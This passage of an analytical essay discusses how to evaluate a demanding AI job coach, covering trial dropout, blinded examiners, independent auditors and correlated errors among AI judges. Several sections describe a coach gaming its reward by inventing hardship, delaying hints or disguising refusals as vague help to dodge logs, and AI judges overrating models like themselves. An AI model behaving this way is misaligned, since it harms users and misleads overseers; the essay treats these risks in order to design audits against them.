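A coach that drives away its weakest participants can raise the average test score, just as it can raise the approval rate. Trials show that people who leave can differ from those who stay. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 285 adults in Hong Kong to ten short chatbot sessions or a waiting list. At the last follow-up, 102 of 140 people in the chatbot group (73%) answered, compared with 132 of 145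 on the waiting list (91%). Those who dropped out had started with more symptoms, averaging 9.6 on a depression scale against 7.0 for those who stayed, and 11.2 against 7.3 on an anxiety scale.

This means the remaining chatbot users were probably healthier, as a group, than those who started. It doesn't prove that the chatbot drove anyone away, since people on a waiting list may stay because they are still waiting for something.

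Losses on this scale are common. Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024) pooled 41 trials in *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* and found that about 22% of chatbot users dropped out. The rate was 18% in studies of up to eight weeks and 27% in longer ones, where people left the chatbot groups more often than the comparison groups. *Rates of Attrition and Dropout in App-Based Interventions for Chronic Disease* reports that app studies lost 43% of participants on average, with higher losses in studies of everyday use than in controlled trials.

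The comparison group can lose about as many people as the treated group, or more. *Differential attrition and engagement in randomized controlled trials* reports almost equal losses in workplace mental health trials. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a trial in which people gave up AI assistants, 86% of the main group finished, compared with 74% of a comparison group that gave them up for only a day. Equal losses can still bias the comparison if different kinds of people leave each group. For example, the hard arm could lose its most discouraged members while the light arm loses the same number of people who found jobs and got busy.

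### How much the missing people could change

Suppose that, a year after the job programme starts, the company invites everyone to an unaided skills test.

| | Hard arm | Light arm |
|---|---|---|
| People in the arm | 500 | 500 |
| Took the test | 300 | 400 |
| Passed | 210 | 240 |
| Pass rate among takers | 70% | 60% |
| Did not take it | 200 | 100 |

Among those who took the test, the hard arm leads by 10 percentage points. To compare the full groups, the company has to consider how the 300 absent people might have done.

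In the worst case for the hard arm, none of its 200 absentees would have passed, and all 100 from the light arm would have. The difference is then

210/500 − (240 + 100)/500 = 42% − 68% = −26 points

In the best case, all 200 would have passed and none of the 100:

(210 + 200)/500 − 240/500 = 82% − 48% = +34 points

So the true difference between these two groups could be anywhere from −26 to +34 points, even before allowing for chance in the lottery. The range is 60 points wide because its width always equals the sum of the percentages missing from each group, here 40% and 20%.

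Neither extreme is likely, so it helps to work out how poorly the hard arm's absentees would have to do to overturn the result. If the light arm's absentees would have passed at the same 60% rate as its takers, the hard arm needs 300 passes to match it. It has 210, so 90 of its 200 absentees (45%) would have to pass. If fewer would, the hard version did worse. That seems quite possible, since the absentees may have left because they were struggling.

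A stronger assumption gives a narrower range. Researchers often use bounds published by the economist David Lee in 2009, which *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (2026) describes as especially influential. These bounds assume that the treatment shifts people's willingness to report in only one direction. Here, extra difficulty may stop some people from taking the test, but it never leads anyone to take it who would otherwise have stayed away. The hard arm's 300 takers would then have taken the test in either arm, and the light arm's 400 takers include about 300 such people and 100 whom the hard version would have put off.

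Nobody knows which 100 those are. If all of them passed, the other 300 have 140 passes (47%). If all of them failed, the other 300 have 240 (80%). The hard arm's 70% is therefore between 10 points lower and 23 points higher. *Randomization Inference For the Always-Reporter Average Treatment Effect* (2026) explains that such a range covers only people who would report in either arm. It therefore leaves out the people the hard version drove away, who are the most worrying group. The assumption may also be false, because some people might stay for a demanding coach but lose interest in an easy one.

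Bounds are more useful when few people are missing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 3.5 to 5% of participants left without providing data on the main outcome. Drop-out differed between the groups in two of the four studies, but the AI still had an advantage over human persuaders under Lee's bounds.

### Finding the people who left

The cheapest way to follow up people who drop out is to use official records, since many who miss a skills test will still be on a payroll. *Correcting for Mortality Among Patients Lost to Follow Up on Antiretroviral Therapy* (Van Cutsem, Ford and colleagues, 2011) used identity numbers to search South Africa's national death register for HIV patients who had stopped coming to a clinic.

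Another remedy is to pay people to look for a random sample of absentees. Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment*, did this in Zambia, where clinics had lost touch with 28,111 of 165,464 patients. Health workers searched for 2,892 of the lost patients by phone, bicycle and motorcycle, and found out whether 2,163 were alive. About 17% of the lost patients had died. Based on the clinics' records alone, an estimated 1.9% of all patients had died within two years. Including the tracing results raised that estimate to 7.0%.

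The same approach could rescue the skills test. Suppose tracers choose 50 absentees at random from each arm, pay them to take the test, and succeed with 40 in each. In the hard arm 12 of the 40 pass (30%), and in the light arm 20 do (50%). If they are typical of the absentees, the hard arm would have had 60 more passes and the light arm 50 more:

(210 + 60)/500 − (240 + 50)/500 = 54% − 58% = −4 points

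The 10-point lead has become a 4-point deficit. Ten people in each sample are still missing. Assuming the best and worst about them gives a range of −8 to +4 points, compared with −26 to +34 before. Finding 80 people has removed most of the doubt, although chance still adds several points on each side because the samples are small.

The tracers should not know which arm each person was in, and should offer everyone the same payment. The people they fail to find will not be a random sample. *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy* compared death rates among lost patients with those among patients still in care. The rates were higher among lost patients whom tracers found in one population, and lower among those whom researchers found through linked records in another. Using both tracing and linked records is safer than relying on one method.

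The company also has to analyse people by their original assignment. If Ruth switches to the lighter version in week 4, she still counts in the hard arm, because moving her would shift the hard version's failures to the lighter arm. The analysis then estimates the effect of assigning someone to the hard version. *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020) points out that the best-case and worst-case range describes the same effect. The company also has to send the follow-up to everyone. Menzel and colleagues sent their one-month questionnaire only to people who had completed the survey on the first day, so it could not reach anyone who had abandoned the chatbot halfway.

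Many trials, including Tong and colleagues' and the one on giving up AI assistants, use a statistical model to allow for missing results. Such models usually assume that absent people resemble others with the same recorded history. That assumption fails if Ruth stays away because of something that happened after her last recorded score. A company can report a model's estimate, but it should print the range next to it.

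### The objection that long follow-up is noisy and intrusive

A critic could say that too much happens in a year to trace a result back to the coach. Anderson and colleagues partly agree. Platforms rarely learn whether a conversation changed anything later, and late results are sparse and noisy, so they are hard to train a model on.

A year's delay is less of a problem for a check than for training. Training has to work out which of thousands of replies deserve the credit, whereas a check only has to compare two groups. Other events during the year, such as a job offer from a cousin, should even out between the groups and only make the comparison less precise. The trial has to be large and the answer comes slowly, so it would be reasonable to check every version after a few weeks and reserve the full year for major changes. Without the long follow-up, the company would have only short-term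 signals, which, according to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), miss how repeated use of AI changes people's skills, relationships and independence.

Following up with people a few weeks after a trial is practical. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 155 of 183 people finished a 21-day trial, and 133 (73% of those who started) answered again four weeks later. A year-long follow-up is unlikely to keep as large a share of participants without money and effort.

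The privacy objection is harder to answer. A person who wanted help with her CV may not want a company looking into her pay a year later. Gebreegziabher and colleagues handled this by keeping browsing records on the user's own computer and asking permission each time a record became relevant. Most participants were comfortable with that, though three of the eight wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses.

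Asking people for permission each time their records are needed protects privacy well, but it lets them decide after they know how things turned out. Someone who is still unemployed may be less willing to share her records than someone with a good job. If only 40% of each arm agreed, 60% of each would be missing, and the range of possible differences between the arms would be 120 percentage points wide.

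The company can do better by asking people, before the lottery, for permission to check their employment, pay and hours once, on a named date. People who refuse could still use the coach outside the trial. As with consent to the programme itself, asking before the lottery keeps the two arms alike, but the result will then apply only to people willing to be checked. The records office could match the names and return only totals for each arm, so that the company doesn't learn what Ruth earns.

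Participants must still be able to withdraw their permission later. If 5% of each arm did so and the records covered everyone else, the range of possible effects would be 10 points wide. That is narrow enough to rule out a large benefit or a large harm, but too wide to detect a difference of 2 or 3 points. Keeping their data anyway would give a more precise answer, but it would violate the consent that allowed the company to run the trial.

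## Assessment by people other than the user and the system's owner

Payroll records can show whether Ruth has a job, but a person has to judge how well she interviews and whether she has drifted away from her friends. Ruth and the company both have a stake in the answer, so somebody else should do the judging.

Ruth's sister sees her every week and remembers what she was like before the programme, but most of what the sister knows about the programme comes from Ruth. A trained examiner sees only a half-hour interview, but can assess hundreds of people by the same standard without knowing which arm of the trial they were in. An auditor examines the company and can find out whether it left people who quit out of its results or changed scores before publishing them. But if the company picks and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to write a favourable report in order to be hired again.

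### What friends and relatives notice

For *Investigating the veracity of self-reported post-traumatic growth* (2015), Blackie, Jayawickreme and colleagues recruited 99 Americans who had been through a seriously distressing event in the past five years, most often the sudden death of someone close. Each named up to three people who had known them since before the event. The participants and about 140 of these friends, relatives and coworkers filled in the same questionnaire, which pairs each positive change with its opposite, such as feeling more self-reliant and feeling less self-reliant.

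Participants' ratings of their overall decline correlated at 0.40 with ratings by people who knew them. For overall growth, the correlation was only 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.32. The people who knew the participants rated decline higher than the participants did, averaging 1.99 against 1.37 on a scale from 0 to 5.

Participants and the people who knew them agreed more about the areas in which the participant had grown than about how much. If a woman with cancer said that she had become closer to her family but found few new possibilities, the people around her tended to rank those areas in the same order. The correlation between participants' and other people's ratings across areas averaged 0.36, and 0.31 after the researchers removed the pattern typical of the whole sample. Blackie and colleagues see this as evidence against the view that reported growth is only a comforting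 illusion, but they can't rule out that friends were repeating what the participants had told them.

Several earlier studies found much more agreement about growth. In those that Blackie and colleagues review, correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.72 between traumatized students and people close to them, and from 0.28 to 0.65 between women with breast cancer and their husbands. Another study used open questions ten years after a breast cancer diagnosis and found agreement only about negative changes. Nobody has a firm explanation for the difference.

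In a later study, *Investigating Corroboration of Self-Perceived Posttraumatic Growth among Sri Lankan Tamil Survivors*, Reynolds, Blackie and colleagues (2022) interviewed 100 pairs of people who had lived through Sri Lanka's civil war. Agreement was about 0.2 for both growth and decline, whereas people who know each other well usually agree at 0.3 to 0.6 about broad traits such as extraversion. The pairs also agreed somewhat about which areas had changed most, but for growth this agreement fell to zero once the researchers removed the pattern common to the sample. Both members of a pair may therefore have been drawing on shared beliefs about what war does to people, without either having observed much. The questionnaire, which psychologists developed with American students, may also have suited these survivors poorly.

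An AI coach can supply a shared belief of this kind. If it tells a thousand people that rejection builds resilience, Ruth may repeat this to her sister, whose agreement then adds no independent evidence. It would be better to ask the sister what she has seen lately, such as how often they met last month and whether Ruth cancelled. Blackie and colleagues recommend repeated ratings of how a person is now. With Ruth's permission, the company should collect the names of people who know her before the lottery and have an outsider ask the same questions at the start and a year later, in both arms. Friends may be most useful for spotting losses, which a coach that explains setbacks as growth is unlikely to report.

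### Examiners who do not know which version a person had

An assessor is "blind" if she doesn't know which treatment a person received. An assessor who believes in hard work might, without meaning to, score Ruth a little higher if she knew Ruth was in the hard arm.

The cleanest way to measure this bias is to have two assessors rate the same patients in the same trial, with only one of them knowing who had the treatment. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of blinding, one of which made this comparison for subjective rating scales. In that study, assessors who knew who had the treatment reported a larger benefit, by about 0.2 standard deviations (95% interval 0.1 to 0.4). In the job programme, where interview scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a bias that large would add 0.4 points to the hard arm's lead, which was 0.1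 in the earlier example.

Comparisons between trials are less consistent. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020) found no evidence of an average difference between trials with and without blinding. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* covered 858 drug trials and found that blinding the assessors made no difference, on average, to the harms they reported. The many other differences between trials could hide an effect of blinding or imitate one, but the few trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors may not be typical. The 2020 study still recommends blinding as a safeguard, which seems right for the job programme, since an interview score depends on judgment and blinding costs little compared with running the trial.

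Outside assessors can report more benefit than the people they assess. *Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression* (Miguel, Harrer and colleagues, 2025) combined 91 trials with 7,250 participants. The benefit of therapy was 0.87 standard deviations when clinicians rated it and 0.75 when patients did. The gap was 0.10 when the clinicians were blind and 0.20 when they were not, although the second figure is too uncertain to exclude zero. There was no gap in trials with adults in general, as opposed to specific groups such as new mothers or older people.

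Patients who knew they had received therapy did not exaggerate its benefit compared with clinicians. This counts in favour of self-report but not of hindsight approval, because the patients rated their current symptoms, not whether their suffering had been worthwhile.

Keeping an examiner blind takes planning. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, looked at 52 recent trials in leading psychiatry journals. In 44 of them the researchers reported that assessors were blind, but only 27 of those reports explained how they were kept blind. The most common method was asking participants not to reveal their treatment, which may fail because people mention ideas they picked up in therapy. Ruth could unblind the examiner by describing her 25 applications a week. Some teams replaced an assessor who had found out, or removed the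 revealing parts of a recording and gave it to a new assessor.

Some researchers also ask assessors to guess who had which treatment. As O'Keeffe explains, correct guesses don't prove that an assessor was tipped off, because she may assume that the people who did well had the new treatment. The job programme's examiner could record her guess and her reason for it. If her reason was "she sounded confident", she could still score the interview, but if it was "she said the coach had stopped giving hints", someone else should score it.

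### Student ratings and results in later courses

A blind examiner can still be misled if the test is predictable. At the United States Air Force Academy, students took common exams, but their teachers had seen the papers in advance. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the academy's records to compare students' results in a teacher's course, their results in later courses, and their ratings of the teacher.

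The academy is unusually suitable for this comparison because it randomly assigns students to teachers in its required courses, and teachers of the same course use the same syllabus. Students who had a poor teacher or did badly in introductory calculus still had to take the second calculus course and several engineering courses. Carrell and West had data on 10,534 students, 421 teachers and 2,820 classes of about 20 students each.

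Teachers who raised results in their own course tended to get better student ratings, but their students did worse in later courses. The calculus teacher who ranked last for later learning was sixth in student ratings and seventh for results in the course. Students of less experienced teachers without doctorates did better in the first course but worse in later ones. Carrell and West suggest that teachers have to choose between teaching that raises the next exam score and teaching that has lasting benefits, and that colleges that promote teachers based on student ratings may be rewarding the wrong choice.

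These findings partly favour a demanding coach. Students gave lower ratings to the teachers who had prepared them better for later work, so an unpopular hard arm could turn out to be the better one. But the study did not measure difficulty, so it doesn't show that the effective teachers were harder on students. It also covers only one institution, with high-achieving students.

An examiner could set everyone an unfamiliar task a year later, whether or not they have found work. The task could go beyond interviewing, for instance by asking people to plan an approach to an employer they have never heard of. Ruth's manager six months into a new job might seem the closest equivalent to the later course, since the manager has no stake in the coach's reputation. But only people who found work have a manager, and the two arms may differ in who found work.

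### Auditors whom the company does not choose

A company can publish a misleading result even if an examiner scores every interview fairly, so somebody has to check the company too. The best evidence on how to arrange this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, factories there with high pollution potential needed a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom they chose and paid themselves. The rules looked strict, since a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row and the regulator could decertify an auditor for false reports.

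Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audit system barely worked. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings. Reported pollution tended to fall just below the legal limit. Engineers who went back to measure found that 29% of the readings had falsely shown a plant to be within the limit.

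The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. In 240 of them nothing changed. The other 233 got a new system:

- A lottery decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited such plants themselves.
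- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. 3ie, which helped fund the trial, later reported that the regulator was changing its rules to make audits independent.

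The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would do little if lenient auditors still got more business.

An AI provider could adopt the lottery, the central fund and the unannounced re-checks with few changes. Paying for accuracy is harder to copy. A pollution auditor's reading can be checked against a physical measurement, but an examiner whose pay depends on agreeing with a second examiner might give everyone an average score to be safe. The provider could more simply stop assigning work to examiners whose scores repeatedly fail the re-check.

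An auditor also can't measure directly how much Ruth grew, the way an engineer can revisit a chimney. The auditor can confirm that she exists, was in the hard arm and had a job on the agreed date, and can have someone score her recorded interview again.

Another weakness is that even under the new system, plants knew when the auditor was coming, so they could have run their filters harder that day. An AI company could similarly show auditors a gentler coach than the one its users get. Auditors should therefore pick real participants at random and, with their permission, read what the coach told them.

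Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, which is presumably why truthful reports led to cleaner air. A company that only receives an unflattering audit may do nothing about it. Publishing the audit would let customers and employment agencies react, but that is a weaker threat than being shut down.

### AI models as assessors

Human examiners are expensive, but an AI model could score every practice interview cheaply. The company might use three models from different developers and count their agreement as strong evidence, which would be reasonable if the models made different mistakes.

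Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested that condition in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by asking models to pick the better of two AI answers, using pairs that already had trusted labels. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different developers, were each right 91 to 93% of the time. But they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been unrelated, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one model alone. On 300 pairs from a safety data set, the models averaged 71% and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

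Choosing a model from a different developer did little to reduce shared errors. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small, openly available ones was much lower, at 0.07. Yet adding five small models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the three best models' 93.3%.

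Using a different type of AI judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models", a different kind of AI judge, on scoring work against written criteria. Both kinds made many of the same errors, even when the researchers switched to each vendor's more advanced version. Possible reasons include overly literal readings of the criteria, similar training, and a tendency to avoid top marks. Human raters also disagreed about some of the work, so some mismatches between human and AI scores may not be AI errors.

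An AI assessor that shares errors with the system under test can score it too highly. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a model that grades other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. It also underrates better models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that trend continues, a newer AI assessor could score more accurately but be less independent of the system it assesses.

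For these reasons, a second model may not provide an independent judgment. Suppose the job coach and the AI assessor both learned from millions of stories in which struggle builds character. The coach tells Ruth that thirty rejections made her stronger, the assessor processes the conversation and rates the claim as convincing, and two more models give the same rating. All four may have produced the same answer because it fits a familiar story.

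The comparison between the arms could also be biased. People in the hard arm had more practice interviews with the coach and may have picked up more of its phrasing. If the assessor's scoring rewards that phrasing, they would score higher, even if employers find it stilted. Hiding each person's arm from the assessor would not prevent this, because the phrasing would still be in the answers.

These studies all used questions with accepted answers. None asked a model to judge whether a person had grown, which may well be harder. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that judges share, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends checking each judge against the truth for each model it grades. The job programme could have blinded human examiners score 200 interviews, including plenty from each arm, and check whether the AI assessor's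 scores are higher than theirs in the hard arm. If they are, the company shouldn't use the AI scores to compare the arms. An AI assessor could still help find recordings that need a closer look.

### A procedure for the job programme

The company could set up its outside assessment in these steps:

1. Before the programme starts, a university, regulator or other body with no stake in AI coaching assembles a pool of examiners and auditors and assigns them by lottery. The company cannot choose, reject or dismiss them.
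2. The company pays the full estimated cost into a fund that this body controls. The fund pays a flat fee, high enough to cover careful work, whatever the results turn out to be.
3. Examiners receive recorded interviews in random order, with those from the start and those from a year later mixed together. Someone else first cuts remarks that reveal the date or the arm. The examiners never see the coach's conversations or its opinion of which setbacks did people good.
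4. Auditors pick 20% of participants at random, including people who quit, and check their assignment, consent and employment without warning the company. Different examiners, who do no other work on the programme, score a sample of the interviews again.
5. The body publishes the results for both arms, along with any disagreement between the examiners.

Someone still has to persuade companies to pay into the fund. Researchers raised the money for the Gujarat experiment, so the experiment doesn't show who would pay for such a system permanently. A regulator could charge every provider a fee, or employment agencies could refuse to buy coaching from companies that don't take part.

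The 20% that worked in Gujarat is not necessarily enough for interviews. Suppose examiners score 200 people from each arm after a year, and second examiners score 20% of those interviews again, 40 from each arm. If the gap between two examiners' scores for the same interview has a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% margin for any bias towards one arm is

1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/40) ≈ 0.44 points

Such a check would catch an examiner who gave the hard arm an extra point, but it could easily miss a bias of 0.4 points, which is four times the gap between the arms. Scoring all 400 interviews twice would narrow the margin to about 0.2 points and take another 200 hours of examiners' time. Because its claim depends on a small difference, the company should either pay for those hours or stop claiming that the hard version teaches people to interview better.

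## Checking whether a system makes things harder than they need to be

Honest examiners can establish that Ruth interviews better than she did a year ago, but not whether she needed 300 applications, exercises without hints and twelve weeks of blunt criticism to improve. If a company credits its coach with growth through hardship, the coach can gain by adding more hardship than the growth requires.

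### How a coach gains from difficulty

A hard task makes ordinary progress look impressive. If Ruth gets an interview after thirty rejections, the coach can call it a breakthrough, but after three there would be little to celebrate.

Late help can also earn more gratitude than prompt help. Suppose Ruth has been stuck on an exercise for 40 minutes when the coach gives her a hint that lets her solve it in two more. She is probably more relieved than if the hint had come after five minutes, even if the extra 35 minutes taught her nothing.

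The coach can even create a problem and then remove it. If it asks trick questions and marks harshly in her first practice interview, then asks ordinary questions and marks fairly in her last, her score will rise even if her skill hasn't changed. Training that rewards approval or visible improvement could produce all of these habits.

Most AI products are under pressure to make things too easy. Denton and colleagues point out that users often give higher immediate ratings to replies that save them mental effort. A company that tries to correct this by rewarding struggle may end up with a coach that withholds too much help. An audit has to be able to detect both too much help and too little.

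### Difficulty that teaches

Psychologists call a difficulty desirable if it makes studying feel harder but helps people remember more later. Little and Bjork (2026), in *A Special Issue Introduction*, review the main examples. People usually remember more if they test themselves instead of rereading, and if they spread their study over several sessions. Mixing different kinds of examples can help too. In one experiment, people learned to recognize painters' styles better when they saw different painters' work mixed together than when they saw each painter's work in a block. Most participants believed the blocks had worked better.

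The benefit of difficulty often appears only after a delay. People who studied the easy way sometimes do better on a test right after studying, but their advantage later disappears or reverses. Auditors who tested people only at the end of each session could therefore mistake helpful difficulty for needless difficulty.

In *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, Robert Bjork (2016), who developed the idea, explains that having to produce an answer is a desirable difficulty only for learners who know enough to succeed at it. Withholding a hint may therefore help an experienced bookkeeper work out how to present her career, but be useless to someone who has never seen a CV. Some difficulties help hardly anyone. *Does Memory Accessibility Affect How Much We Learn from Studying?* notes that multitasking makes studying harder and impairs learning.

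Learners often misjudge which kind of difficulty they are facing. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly divided 149 physics students at Harvard into two groups. In the first class, one group listened to a polished lecture while the other tried each problem in small teams before the instructor explained it. The groups swapped methods for the next class. Both methods used the same slides, handouts and solutions.

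After each class the students rated how much they had learned and took a 12-question test. With the active method they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. In interviews, most students described the active classes as disjointed and frustrating. Deslauriers and colleagues think students mistook the lecture's smoothness for learning and their own confusion for a lack of it.

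Students don't always misjudge how much they learned, so this result doesn't justify a coach in dismissing every complaint. In a similar trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more in the active class. They had studied for more years than the Harvard students, which may have made them better judges. The Harvard trial also covered only two classes, and it tested students immediately, so it doesn't show how much they remembered a month later.

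Deslauriers and colleagues recommend telling students early on that the effort is worthwhile. When they tried this in a later course, an instructor spent 20 minutes explaining the evidence, and 75% of students said it made them feel more favourable towards active learning. The explanation was true in that course, but a coach could say the same about difficulty that teaches people nothing, and they might accept it just as readily.

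### What happens when AI removes the difficulty

Experiments with AI help show what people can lose when a system makes things too easy. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. During maths practice, some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a version designed to give hints, and the rest had no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, but on a later exam taken without AI, its users scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. The hint version raised practice grades by 127%, and its users scored about the same on the exam as students who had practised without AI.

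Bastani and colleagues report that students who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. Lost practice may not explain all of the harm. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the chatbot gave the correct answer only 51% of the time, so some students may have learned its mistakes.

That explanation doesn't fit the experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), because the AI assistant had the correct solutions. Some participants had the assistant for a series of problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. The table compares how people did on those three problems.

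| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as giving up. All the differences were statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the larger fractions experiment.

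The first experiment probably overestimates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. The AI group kept 185 of 191 people, while the other group kept 120 of 163. When the researchers repeated the experiment and screened people with an unaided test beforehand, the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6.

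How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the repeat experiment, people who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had the assistant. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the hint users may have differed in other ways. The sessions were also only about 15 minutes long, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

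Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar pattern among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. On a quiz taken without AI, those who had used an AI assistant averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The assistant had not made them significantly faster. Seven people who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, but four who had it write all their code averaged 39%.

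A pilot for that study shows how to remove difficulty that isn't teaching anything. Several programmers without AI lost time on basic Python syntax, and only 60% finished both tasks. Shen and Tamkin wanted to know how well people learned the new library, so they gave everyone hints about syntax. In the main study, 22 of the 26 people without AI finished, and that group still learned more than the group with AI.

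A longer trial tested who should decide when students get help. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes more than 200 chess students who trained for three months. Those who received tips only when the software offered them improved by 64%, while those who got the same tips but could also ask for more improved by 30%. By the end, the second group was asking for the best move every three or four turns, although some said they knew it was bad for them. The difference between the groups was still there weeks later, so a coach can be right to refuse help that someone wants.

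AI help doesn't always harm learning. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?* combined 29 studies and found an average benefit of 0.61 standard deviations, with larger gains for students who managed their own learning well. But the experiments above show that an audit that always favoured less difficulty would also do damage. If it pushed the coach to write Ruth's letters for her, she would have an easier twelve weeks but might learn much less.

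### Running the audit

The third part of the growth claim was that less hardship would not have done as well. The company can test it in these steps:

1. **Log the choices.** Software that the coach can't edit records every time the coach adds a task, raises the difficulty, or refuses or delays help. Each entry includes the time, what the person asked for and what easier option was available.
2. **Lower the difficulty at random.** A lottery gives some people an easier version. A smaller group gets a harder one, so that the audit can also find out whether the coach is too soft.
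3. **Test people without help.** Blinded examiners test everyone after a delay, and payroll records show who is in work.
4. **Look for the least hardship that gives the same result.** If the easier version does as well, the company makes it standard and tests a still easier one against it.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a good model for such a trial. Students at ten high schools in Taipei learned Python for five months with the same lessons and the same chatbot. A lottery decided whether they got practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard, or problems that an algorithm matched to their progress. The platform kept time-stamped logs, and outside graders marked a written exam that students took without AI. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with matched problems scored 0.15 standard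 deviations higher, with no extra teaching time. The best level of difficulty may therefore differ from person to person, and the job programme should check whether beginners and experienced workers need different versions.

The hard arm combines a heavy application load, withheld hints and blunt criticism, so comparing it with the light arm can't show which of these elements is useful. In its next round, the company could use a separate lottery for each element to assign people to the hard or light version. That makes eight combinations, with about 125 people in each. To judge the hints, the company would compare the 500 people who had to wait for them with the 500 who did not, and it would do the same for the other two elements. Each comparison would be about as precise as the original trial if the effect of one element doesn't depend much on the others.

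The company can also randomize single decisions. If the coach refuses 30,000 requests for hints during the programme, the software could give the hint anyway in a random 10% of those cases. Comparing how people with and without the hint later do on similar exercises would show which refusals tend to be pointless. This takes little effort, but later performance also depends on everything else that has happened since, so it can't replace a comparison of whole programmes.

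The company needs to define "the same result" before the trial starts. Suppose it decides that a loss of less than half a point in the practice interview doesn't matter. The hard arm led by 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.35, so the lighter version is close enough. If the largest acceptable loss in employment is 3 percentage points, the trial can't show that the lighter version is good enough, because the interval includes a loss of about 5 points. Ruling out a 3-point loss would take about 4,360 people in each arm, even if the two versions are equally good.

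Small losses can add up as the company tries easier and easier versions. Three reductions that each lose 0.4 points would all pass a half-point limit, but the total loss would be 1.2 points. The company should therefore keep a group on the original version and compare every new version with that group as well.

Until the evidence is clearer, it would be fairer to make the light version standard and let people choose the hard one after reading an honest forecast. The hard version's extra distress is already measurable, but its benefit is only possible. A defender of the hard version could reasonably argue that the company shouldn't drop something that may help people find work, and this arrangement would keep it available.

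### How the audit can go wrong

A company that wants to keep its hard version could deliberately make the light one poor. The coach might answer people in the light version more slowly, or give them shorter feedback and worse job leads, so that they do badly for reasons unrelated to difficulty. A comparison can also be unfair by accident. Chung and colleagues found that most earlier experiments on adapting the order of problems either changed several things at once or used a weak comparison. The Harvard physics trial did better by giving both groups the same information. In the job programme, someone outside the company should design the light version, and readers who don't know which version a reply came from should compare the quality of the feedback.

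The coach can also make things harder in ways the log doesn't record. If the log counts refused hints, the coach can give a hint too vague to be useful, which the log will record as help. It could also set fewer exercises but write confusing instructions. The company should therefore measure what people go through as well as what the coach decides. It can record how long people take to solve a problem after asking for help, and how many hours a week they spend on the programme. The auditors who read participants' conversations can also look for vague hints and confusing instructions.

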